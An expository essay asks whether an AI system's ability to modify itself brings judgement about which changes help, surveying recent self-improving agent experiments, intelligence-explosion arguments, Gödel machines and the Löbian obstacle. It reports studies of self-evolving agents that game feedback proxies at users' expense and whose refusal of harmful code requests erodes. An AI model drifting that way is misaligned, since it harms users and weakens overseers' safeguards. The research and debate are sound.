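# Does the ability to modify oneself bring good judgement about which modifications help?

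## What self-modification is and where judgement enters

Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own instructions, code, weights, learning process or architecture. (Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine a neural network's behaviour.) The term covers useless and harmful changes as well as good ones. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the system better by a stated measure. Programs that alter themselves date back decades, but self-modification has become far more practical in recent years because language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can now write working code. That includes their own scaffold, which many researchers call a "harness". The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a language model into an agent that can carry out tasks.

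Suppose such an agent is allowed to edit its own files. Its records of past work have grown long, so it proposes a new memory system that stores short summaries instead of full transcripts. It can write the code, install it and restart. Can we infer anything from this ability about whether the new memory system will help?

On present evidence, the ability to modify oneself tells us very little about whether one can judge which modifications help. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe an experiment close to self-modification. Their system, AIDE², uses one agent to rewrite the code of another agent of the same general design, including its memory. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites. It had the same permission to edit throughout, but only seven rewrites were kept, and some of the others did not run at all. Seven in 99 is the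 acceptance rate, the share of proposed changes that a system keeps after testing. This is not the same as the share that help, because a rewrite had to beat the best version so far, so the loop may have discarded some that improved on the original, and a noisy test can let a worthless change through. The final agent contains a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions with lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed that rule over later runs, it never changed a choice.

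Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, report a case in which permission to modify code led to almost no improvement. They gave an editing agent a command line, a file editor and permission to change any part of a codebase, and asked it to produce better graders of solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The starting grader scored zero because it did not put its answers in the required format. After 50 attempts, the median gain across five runs was still 0.0. Editing agents that had developed on other tasks made substantial gains with the same permissions, so the first agent did not fail for lack of access. The result does not show whether it lacked good ideas or the ability to recognise them.

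### What a system can change about itself

In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold around it. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, which take more computation and affect the model's behaviour broadly.

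Prompts and memory, which are mostly text, are the easiest things to change. Many current agents write notes to themselves after a task, including "skills", which are reusable instructions for a type of job. Adding a note takes almost no effort, but even here the benefit is uncertain. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) reports that skills written by models raised performance in 75% of the pairings of writer and user tested, and lowered it in the other 25%. *SkillEvolBench* (2026) covers ten models that wrote their own skills. When the models revised their skills only after failures, one model improved, one stayed level and eight got worse. Constant revision worked better, with five models improving and three getting worse.

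The scaffold's code is one level up. AIDE² and the hyperagents both modify this code without changing the underlying model's weights.

Some systems do change weights. *Harness-S* (2026) cites as examples self-rewarding models, which train on scores they generate themselves, and SEAL, which generates its own training data. In such systems the model influences what it learns, but the learning algorithm usually stays as people wrote it.

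Changing that algorithm, or the network's layout, is a deeper form of self-modification. AI systems contribute to such work today, but mostly for other models. Srikanth and colleagues cite agents that generate training data, select data for pretraining (the long first phase of a language model's training) and improve the pretraining procedure. An older technique, neural architecture search, uses one program to look for good layouts for another network.

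Finally, a system might leave itself unchanged and build a separate successor. AI companies increasingly delegate coding and research to language models, so today's models help make the next ones, but people still have to do part of the work.

Ren and colleagues also offer a formal definition of self-improvement that covers changes to weights and scaffold alike. Somewhat simplified, it reads:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ, s)

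Here Aₜ is the agent's configuration at time t, s is a signal that the agent's own activity produces (such as a test result or a critique), and U is the rule that turns the signal into a lasting change. A conversation that the agent discards at the end of a task is not a lasting change. The formula describes only self-modification. It has no term for whether Aₜ₊₁ is better than Aₜ, so somebody or something still has to establish that the change is an improvement.

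### One round in four steps

A round of self-modification has four steps: propose, predict, test, and keep or undo. In the memory example, the agent writes the new code and predicts how the code will affect its work. It then runs the changed version on some tasks, compares the results with the old version's, and either keeps the new code or restores the old.

Proposing a change and then keeping or undoing it requires little more than access. A script that deletes random lines from its own source file can make any number of changes and, with a backup copy, reverse them all, but it has no way to distinguish a good deletion from a bad one.

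Judgement about changes belongs to the two middle steps, prediction and testing. To predict a change's effect, a system needs some understanding of how its parts work together. To test the change, it needs suitable tasks, a score that reflects what matters, and enough repetitions to tell a real gain from luck. Making a good proposal also takes judgement, but an agent that drops its weaker ideas before writing any code has in effect made a prediction about each of them, and permission to edit its files does not by itself make those predictions good.

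Existing systems give very different weight to prediction and testing. According to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), recent agents accept a rewrite either because the model judges that it looks useful or because a single overall score goes up. An agent that relies on the model's judgement predicts that the rewrite will help but does not test it. AIDE² tests each candidate without needing a prediction. It runs the candidate on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget, averages the scores on data that the candidate never sees, and keeps the candidate only if the average beats the best so far. *Self-Harness* (2026) argues for testing because self-improvement should rest on evidence of behaviour and not only on the proposer's reasons for a plausible edit.

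"Keep" can also mean different things. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) presents ALMA, a system in which a language model designs memory for a game-playing agent. The model reads the logs of earlier designs, plans a new one, writes it as code and has up to three attempts to fix errors. ALMA then measures how often the agent succeeds with that memory. It produced 43 designs in 11 rounds and kept the weak ones as well as the strong, because a weak design may be a useful starting point for a later one.

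The judgement can come from outside the system. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could rewrite its own rules of thumb. Ren and colleagues note that its practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed the unproductive rules by hand. For any self-modifying system, we therefore need to ask separately whether it can make a change, whether it can predict if the change will help, and whether it can find out afterwards if it did.

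### Better at what, for whom, over what period

Calling a change beneficial has a definite meaning only if we specify which quality it improves, for whom and over what period.

The quality matters because gains in one kind of task often come with losses in another. Srikanth and colleagues compared two of their rewritten agents, from steps 47 and 85, in a held-out evaluation, which uses tasks that played no part in producing or selecting the changes. The later agent did best on two of the four benchmarks and the earlier agent on the other two. Memory designs show the same pattern. The final AIDE² agent reads a compact summary of its past attempts where the original read the full record, and it does better overall, although the researchers cannot say which of its many changes caused the improvement. In *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026), by contrast,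 the successful designs for recalling conversations kept the raw text, because extracted memories omitted details needed to answer later questions. So the summarising memory in the opening example might help an agent that optimises code and harm one that must remember what a customer said last month. *MemEvolve* (2025) posits that no memory architecture is best for every task.

When an agent learns from other people's reactions, it may change in ways that help some people at the expense of others. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback. The agent begins to offer refunds that nobody has requested, which may please customers but costs the company money. Feedback here is a proxy, a measurable score used in place of the quality one cares about. The researchers then gave leading models 40 invented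 case histories from sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, top models took the action that had previously scored well, at the expense of users or other interested parties. Because the researchers invented the histories, this figure measures how susceptible the models are, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

A change that helps an agent in the first hour can hurt it by the end of the run. The original AIDE² agent, for example, copied its whole history into every prompt. This kept all the information and added little length at the start of a job, when the history was short. But the prompts kept growing, and on two benchmarks they reached about 50 times the length of the final agent's. On a fixed budget, longer prompts leave less money for further attempts, and a trial of the first few steps would not reveal this problem.

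Some losses stay hidden longer because nobody is measuring them. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect lessons from its own software repairs over three rounds. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, a drop that a team tracking only coding scores would have had no reason to look for.

### Metacognition, monitoring and control

Psychologists who study metacognition, the knowledge and regulation of one's own thinking, distinguish judging oneself from acting on oneself. Nelson and Narens (1990) divided mental processes into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which supervises it. The meta-level uses information from the object level to judge how the work is going, which is called monitoring, and sends information back to change what happens next, which is called control. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, uses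 the example of a student preparing for an exam. Reading and memorising are object-level work, sensing that they have not learned a chapter is monitoring, and deciding to reread it is control.

Write access to one's own code is a very powerful form of control, but it does not by itself improve monitoring. Judging a change also takes more than ordinary monitoring, because the agent must estimate how well a version of itself that does not exist yet would perform. Similarly, a student may be right that a chapter has not sunk in and still choose a poor way to study it.

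AI researchers use these words more loosely. Zhang and colleagues use "metacognitive self-modification" to mean that an agent can edit the procedure it uses to edit itself. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this extends control, but monitoring improves only if an edit happens to add it. Some edits in Zhang and colleagues' experiments did, because the agents wrote themselves tools for tracking their own performance. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that most self-improving agents still depend on fixed loops that people designed. If so, when such an agent gets better, whoever built the test deserves part of the credit for good judgement.

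None of this implies that a machine is conscious. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, recommend that "metacognition", when applied to AI, refer to a functional capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity, not to subjective awareness. Researchers can test for this capacity as they would for any other ability. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, write that current language models have rudimentary forms of metacognition. On easier mathematics problems, for example, models can tell whether a step led in the right direction.

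### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is repeated self-improvement in which each improved version makes the next change. Some people use the term more loosely. The eight-day AIDE² run fits only the looser use, because a single agent built by people wrote all 99 proposals, though each accepted rewrite became the code that the next step edited. The intelligence explosion hypothesis, which I. J. Good described in the 1960s, is that recursive self-improvement would raise machine intelligence far beyond the human level in a short time. Recursive self-improvement need not have this result, because a system could improve itself for years and gain only a little each time.

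## The argument for rapid self-improvement and its missing premise

Good (1965) made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

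Later writers have filled in the steps. In full, the argument needs six premises:

1. People will build a machine that is more intelligent than any person.
2. The machine can change its own design or build a successor.
3. Some of the changes open to it would make it substantially more capable.
4. The machine can tell which changes those are, by prediction or by testing, well enough that the changes it keeps are improvements on balance.
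5. Each improved machine is at least as good as its predecessor at finding and recognising the next improvement.
6. Each round takes little time, and nothing interrupts the process.

If all six premises hold, there will be an intelligence explosion. Premise 4 usually goes unstated. Writers tend to assume it by using words such as "design" or "capacity", which already imply that the machine succeeds.

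### Where the argument assumes good judgement

Good relies on premise 4 when he discusses a machine that modifies itself. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He writes that this would not be a serious obstacle, because the machine could gradually improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". To improve this way, the machine must also know which equipment will help. Good's definition includes this ability, since choosing equipment well is an intellectual activity. He is more cautious about human designers. He says that people need to understand more about the brain or about thought to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and that they will find the right settings for it by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment.

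The philosopher David Chalmers gives a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for machines of at least human level, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". Defeaters are disasters, lack of motivation, deliberate prevention and anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their capacities.

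The last step is a chain of systems that starts with the first AI+ system, which Chalmers calls AI₁. He calls the gap in intelligence between AI₁ and its creator δ. If every system in the chain can create one smarter than itself by at least δ, the chain eventually reaches AI++. If δ is a ratio, the chain need not be very long, since a 10% gain per generation gives a hundredfold increase after 49 generations.

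The chain depends on Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He explains in a footnote that someone with the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. A machine might be able to write the code for a better successor but unable to pick that code out from a thousand worse drafts. It would fail even with motivation and favourable circumstances, so it would lack the capacity in Chalmers's sense. His argument remains valid, but only because his thesis already includes the assumption that judgement grows with intelligence.

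Chalmers recognises this problem, noting that the thesis might fail because "systems that are more intelligent need not be better designers". He lists this doubt separately from diminishing returns and upper limits on intelligence. Later in the article, he answers those two but gives this one no separate reply.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses economics to ask what returns an AI gets when it reinvests its problem-solving ability in improving that ability. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until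 the physicists shut it down. By analogy, an AI whose k is below 1 soon stops improving, while a k well above 1 on a short timescale would be an intelligence explosion.

Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. This calculation required understanding how neutrons behave, but stacking the bricks did not. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that nobody yet understands thinking machines as well as Fermi understood his pile, so people cannot calculate k for an AI. But an AI that modifies itself may be in the same position, able to make changes without knowing what they will do.

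Yudkowsky's k also combines how good the available improvements are with how well the AI chooses among them, and we need to keep these apart. He largely sets aside the second by assuming that the AI is roughly rational and invests where it expects the highest returns. For example, he says that an investment that multiplies an AI's resources by 1.001 every hour is vastly better than one that multiplies them by 100 in a year. This is correct, because the hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold over the year. Losses compound in the same way, so an AI that made itself 0.1% worse every hour without noticing would lose more than 99.9% of its ability in a year.

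His scenarios for how an explosion might begin do include a source of judgement. In one, researchers make a breakthrough that enables an AI to "understand and redesign more of its own cognitive algorithms". In another, many self-modifying systems compete under a "fitness evaluator", which scores them. The first scenario assumes that the AI has the understanding it needs. The second doesn't require understanding, but somebody has to build an evaluator that measures the right thing.

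The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single AI would pull ahead of everyone else in this way. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debate the question in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). In Yudkowsky's account of Hanson's view, which he notes Hanson has not confirmed, k stays only slightly above 1. On this view, the whole world economy contributes to AI research, and no one system's work on itself makes up more than a tiny fraction of the total. If that is right, no single machine needs good judgement about its own design, because many researchers, companies and customers sort the good changes from the bad. Progress would also stay closer to the pace of an economy.

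### Access without understanding

Suppose a surgeon gave a chess grandmaster a device that could strengthen or weaken any of the roughly 100 trillion connections in her brain. Her skill at chess depends on those connections but does not include any knowledge of them, so she would have no idea which ones to adjust. Becoming the best player in the world would not help her much in choosing.

The sceptic's case against premise 4 is that a system can be able to change a mechanism without understanding it, and can be good at tasks without being good at redesigning whatever performs them. A language model's weights are far easier to read and write than a brain, which Yudkowsky calls "undocumented spaghetti code", and he counts this as a major advantage of machines. But the weights are undocumented too. Being able to solve a hard mathematics problem does not make a model able to predict what would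 happen if it changed some of the weights it used to solve it.

Chalmers, who is on the other side of the debate, gives some of the best examples. He points out that people can already create human-level intelligence by having children, and that getting better at this method would not produce geniuses. He makes a similar point about brain emulation, which means copying a brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Past a certain point, making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Someone with a perfect emulation could edit every simulated neuron but would still need research to find out which edits help. Chalmers thinks that emulations would make this research easier, and he may be right.

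Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He wrote that a relatively small difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this confuses intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they were much less able to design intelligent systems. If so, something other than general intelligence made Turing good at designing them.

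Chalmers has a way around this, because he allows his argument to be restated without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires only some ability G that increases in proportion to the ability to create systems with more G, such as programming ability. Thorstad replies that the Turing example does not support this version either, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small. This seems right, since the argument requires a good designer to produce a better designer, and the example shows only that one produced a useful machine.

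The sceptic argues that someone has to show that intelligence and design judgement go together, because this does not follow from a machine's intelligence or from its access to its own code. The two may turn out to be closely linked, and the argument does not prove that intelligent machines will be poor judges of changes to themselves.

### Is an ultraintelligent machine a good judge by definition?

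The quickest reply to the sceptic comes from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Judging whether a new design will work is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better at it than people are.

The reply is valid, but it moves the doubt from premise 4 to premise 1. The question is now whether and when anyone will build a machine that meets the definition. A machine might surpass people at mathematics and programming long before it surpasses them at foreseeing the effects of changes to its own design. It would not be ultraintelligent until it surpassed them at both. The definition doesn't specify how long this might take. According to Chalmers, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

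Good's definition also sets no minimum accuracy for the machine's judgement, because it only compares the machine with people. If people are poor at predicting how a change to a mind will turn out, a machine could far surpass them and still often be wrong.

The comparison with people becomes less useful after the first step. Chalmers reasons that if people designed a machine that is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something more intelligent than itself. But for the process to continue, the second machine must be a better designer than the first, and knowing that both are better than people doesn't establish that. The second machine is a better designer if it is better at every intellectual activity, but it may not be if it is better only at most of them.

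Most defenders today would not want to rely on Good's definition. Yudkowsky calls Good's starting point "much too strong", meaning that an explosion could begin with a machine far below ultraintelligence. Chalmers also says that in principle the process could start below human level, with any system that can improve itself. These claims make an explosion seem nearer, but Good's definition does not guarantee that a machine below ultraintelligence is a good judge. A defender who wants the early start must therefore show by some other means that the machine can recognise improvements.

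G, Chalmers's substitute for intelligence, has the same problem. We could define G to include good judgement about changes, which would make an increase in G more likely to lead to further increases. But we would have to ask whether such a single ability exists, and whether people can build machines that have more of it than they do. If G is programming ability alone, people have a better idea of how to build such machines, but it is less certain that G includes the judgement.

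### Engineers who do not fully understand what they build

Defenders can also reply that the sceptic asks for too much, since human engineers make progress even though they rarely understand their creations completely. Yudkowsky notes that the largest processors of the early 2010s had more than two billion transistors, too many for people to design without help from computers. He also discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its individual moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well as it did, but they could predict that it would win by inspecting its code.

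Chess programs kept improving after that, and much of the improvement came from software. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which had an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of around 2,700, with the later Deep Rybka 3, which was rated 3,202 and ran on about a fifth of the computing power. Deep Rybka 3's programmers did not need a complete theory of chess or of thinking to make it stronger.

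This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that self-improvement requires full understanding, but it gives less support to the idea of a rapid explosion. Chess programmers can find out whether a change helped by having the new version play many games, and the rules of chess determine who won. Deep Rybka's rating, for example, is based on 1,251 games. The programmers may have predicted the effects of many of their changes badly, but they had an excellent way to check the results, which a machine that redesigns its general reasoning does not automatically have.

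Engineers are also separate from the thing they are changing. A bad bridge design does not impair the engineer's ability to notice cracks. A system that modifies itself can damage the part it uses to judge modifications, and then it may approve further damage. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the tests separate from the system, but that separation is not automatic.

Finally, progress by partly informed trial and error has so far gone at a human pace. Yudkowsky answers that machines could think much faster. At a million times human speed, a machine would do a year's worth of human thinking in 31 seconds. This would help a great deal with changes the machine can evaluate by thinking, but when it has to run an experiment, its progress also depends on how long the experiment takes.

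### A slight edge and an undo button

Another reply is that even if the machine is a poor judge, it may only need to do slightly better than chance, as long as it can undo its mistakes. Over many rounds, it would keep the good changes, reverse the bad ones and steadily improve.

Chalmers observes that evolution produced human intelligence without any forethought, which suggests that people, who do have forethought, should be able to do the same much faster. Yudkowsky develops this into one of his main arguments. He stresses that random mutation, recombination and natural selection produced large gains in intelligence on the way to modern humans despite being very inefficient. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. If such a slow and blind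 process could produce large gains in intelligence, he argues, intelligent designers working on themselves should do far better.

Evolution shows that prediction is unnecessary when selection is good enough. But natural selection favours whatever actually reproduces, so it doesn't rely on an estimate of reproductive success that might be wrong, and it had millions of years to work. A machine using this method would need a test that captures what it means to be more capable, and for a rapid explosion the test would also have to be quick.

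Being able to undo changes has a similar limitation. It lets a system act on a judgement made after a change, but the system must first discover that the new version is worse.

We can also work out how large the "slight edge" must be. Say that a proportion p of proposed changes help, each by an amount g, and the rest do harm, each by an amount h. A test accepts a share a of the helpful changes and a share b of the harmful ones. If the effects simply add up, the system improves on average only if

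p × a × g > (1 − p) × b × h

Suppose one change in ten helps, and helpful and harmful changes are equally large. A test that accepts 60% of the helpful changes and 40% of the harmful ones is better than chance. But out of 100 proposals, it accepts 6 helpful changes and 36 harmful ones, so the system gets worse. To break even, the test would have to accept helpful changes at nine times the rate of harmful ones. A test slightly better than chance is enough only if good proposals are about as common as bad ones, or if the good ones help much more than the bad ones hurt.

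Defenders reasonably answer that the system can compare each new version with the best earlier one and go back if overall performance has fallen. Thirty-six accumulated harmful changes would be much easier to detect than a single one. But these comparisons protect only what the test measures, not unmeasured qualities such as the coding agent's willingness to refuse harmful requests in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. Experiments are needed to find out whether testing can make up for poor prediction in practice.

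### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, published an essay in 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet's essay comes closest to the doubt about judgement when it discusses who designs AI. He thinks that no individual could do it alone and that a civilisation does it over a long time, with most of the ability to do it lying in shared tools such as books, mathematics and computers. He therefore expects that a superhuman AI will be no more able than any one of us to develop an AI greater than itself.

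Yudkowsky replies that this would follow only from the very strong premise that when civilisation has put great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further on its own. Games show that the premise is false in general. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over many generations, but in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to teach itself to play far better than any human, without studying human games. Yudkowsky also mentions that Kasparov won a match against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that many minds together do not always outperform one good one. Yudkowsky says that if designing AI is different from these cases, Chollet needs to explain why.

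One possible explanation is that Go has an exact test that takes very little computation. The rules determine who has won, so AlphaGo Zero could play against itself at high speed and learn from the results. People had also designed its learning procedure, and the program did not have to judge whether another would be better. A system that tries to improve its general reasoning has no comparable rules for determining whether it has succeeded, although computers can check many programs and mathematical proofs automatically. AlphaGo Zero is therefore stronger evidence of what a machine can do with a good test than of what it can do without one.

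Chollet also argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive for long, because it has built-in expectations of hands and a moving head. He concludes that adjusting an agent's brain is not enough to make it arbitrarily intelligent. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience to adapt to a new situation, but he denies that it must need a lot. He sees no problem if an AI takes three days to learn to use an octopus's body. This is a fair response for a single change, but the delay could add up over repeated self-modification, because a redesigned system may need practice before anyone can test it fairly. With three days of practice per version, a hundred successive rounds would take 300 days.

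The two also disagree about what limits AI research at present. Chollet writes that human brains were never a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky finds this implausible. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, progress might be 50 times faster, partly because the researchers would have to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. He also guesses that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most. These are rough guesses, but they imply that even a strong defender of the intelligence explosion expects the need for experiments to reduce much of the gain from faster thinking.

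### Poor judgement and diminishing returns

A machine could choose its modifications perfectly and still fail to take off. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase in intelligence that leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every change is an improvement, but if the increases keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. This problem of diminishing returns concerns premises 3 and 5. Conversely, many 10% improvements may be available to a machine that cannot tell them apart from harmful changes.

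A formula that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom helps to separate the two:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to produce one more unit of intelligence. Poor judgement lowers the quality of the effort and so reduces optimisation power, while diminishing returns increase recalcitrance. Both slow progress, so they can look the same from the outside.

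Apart from his point about Turing, Thorstad mostly argues that the problem is difficult. He gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow explosively, all of which could apply even to a machine with flawless judgement. Extraordinary claims need strong evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical limits such as energy and the size of atoms constrain progress, and large increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in performance.

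Thorstad's evidence on ideas is the most detailed. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity in the industry fell by a factor of eighteen, so companies had to put in far more money and labour to keep up the pace. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He adds that this pattern is a feature of the problems and not of the agents who work on them, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

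Defenders had already responded to several of these points in earlier work. Yudkowsky argues that human evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns, since the major steps in brain development did not each take ten times as long as the one before. He blames much of the apparent slowdown in science on the way people organise research, which need not affect a single unified machine. In the reply that MIRI published, he says that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy has kept growing. Chalmers's argument works even if returns eventually diminish, provided the proportionality thesis is true of one type of system over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

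Thorstad would reply to this last point that nobody has shown that returns will hold up even for that long. He accepts that early research often brings constant or increasing returns, and criticises Chalmers for taking his one example from the very beginning of computing. Neither side can settle the matter with historical analogies alone, because chip manufacturing and human evolution are both very different from a machine that redesigns itself, and they support different conclusions.

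The defenders' answers about evolution, institutions and bottlenecks do not depend on how good a machine's judgement is, so they do not show that it will know which changes to keep. Diminishing returns can make judgement harder, because small improvements are easier to confuse with luck than large ones. If tests are equally noisy, the number of trials needed to detect a gain rises with the inverse square of its size. A system that has used up its 10% gains and is now looking for 0.1% gains therefore needs roughly 10,000 times as many trials to recognise one.

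## Mathematical models of agents that can rewrite themselves

The argument for rapid self-improvement assumes that a machine can tell which changes will make it more capable. In a mathematical model, we can start with perfect judgement and then weaken it gradually. Although these models omit too much of the complexity of real systems to predict how a particular AI system will behave, they can show what perfect judgement would require and how much damage small errors could do.

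### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that changes its own code only after it has proved that the change is worth making. It can rewrite any part of that code, including the part that looks for proofs.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the resources each computation uses and whatever its programmers know about the environment. They also include a utility function, a formula for what the machine should achieve. In Schmidhuber's main example, this is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

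The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

u(make the rewrite at time t₁) > u(keep the present code at time t₁)

The machine makes the rewrite if it finds a proof before t₁. A machine that keeps its present code will continue searching and may find something better later, so the right-hand side includes the value of waiting. The proof therefore shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for any other that the searcher might find. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that the machine never takes a small gain that rules out a larger one. This optimality is relative to the axioms and the utility function, and it holds only if the axioms are consistent.

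A Gödel machine relies entirely on predicting whether a modification will help, and never needs to undo one. If the agent from the opening example were a Gödel machine, it would have to prove, before replacing its full transcripts with short summaries, that the summaries will bring more total reward over the rest of its life. The proof would need axioms about the jobs people will give it and about how a language model behaves when it reads a summary. Nobody knows how to write such axioms. Programmers could assume less, for example only that the environment follows some unknown probability distribution from a large family, but then the agent could prove fewer theorems. And if an axiom is false, the agent could make a harmful rewrite on the basis of a valid proof.

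The search for proofs can also take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and it gives the shorter ones more time. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length l gets about 1/Kˡ of the time. He proves that as problems get harder, the search time grows no faster than the time the best proof-writing program would need, apart from a constant factor. But that factor is Kˡ. With ten instructions and a program 30 instructions long, it is 10³⁰, and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need more than 30,000 years for that many steps. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can reuse proof-writing programs that worked before and can rewrite the searcher to remove such delays, but it still has to find its first useful proof with the initial searcher.

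Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must therefore ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that this should not worry us, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong, because people make progress without proofs. Doctors, for example, adopt a drug because it worked in trials, without a proof that it will help the next patient. Practical systems inspired by the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also use tests in place of proofs.

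Some rewrites are easy to prove useful, however. Suppose that a machine can double the speed of one of its subroutines without changing the output, and that the rewrite takes almost no time. It can prove that the faster version is better without calculating the utility of either. Even if some rewrites can't be proved useful, a machine can choose ones simple enough to check, and engineers already verify some software this way. Proof is most promising for changes that make a program use fewer computing resources without altering its behaviour. An intelligence explosion would probably most need changes to how a system learns about an uncertain world, where proof is least promising.

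### The Löbian obstacle

One reason to want proofs anyway is that a self-improving system might make a very large number of changes. To have a 90% chance of making a billion changes without lasting harm, it would have to keep the risk from each one to about one in ten billion. Ordinary testing rarely gives that much confidence.

But an agent that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that relies on them too. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, which is known as the Löbian obstacle after the logician Martin Löb. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report from MIRI, treat it as part of the broader problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are much more intelligent than it is. The agent cannot predict everything such a version will do, so it has to trust the design, as Deep Blue's programmers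 trusted theirs without predicting each move.

Say that agent A uses a proof system T and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. A is thinking of building B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same proof system. A would like to reason as follows:

1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
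3. So everything that B does will be safe.

Most of us would accept this argument, but A must prove each step in T, and it generally can't prove the second. Löb's theorem applies to any proof system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Under this theorem, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can also prove P. Let P be the statement that a certain action is safe. T can prove step 2 for that action only if it can prove that the action is safe. If T could prove step 2 for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

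A therefore has to check B's possible actions one at a time, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter agent. A could instead give B a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can often prove that everything a weaker one proves is true. But B would then have to give its own successor a still weaker system. An agent that starts with the strongest of ten such systems can hand over to a trusted successor only nine times, and each successor can prove less than the one before.

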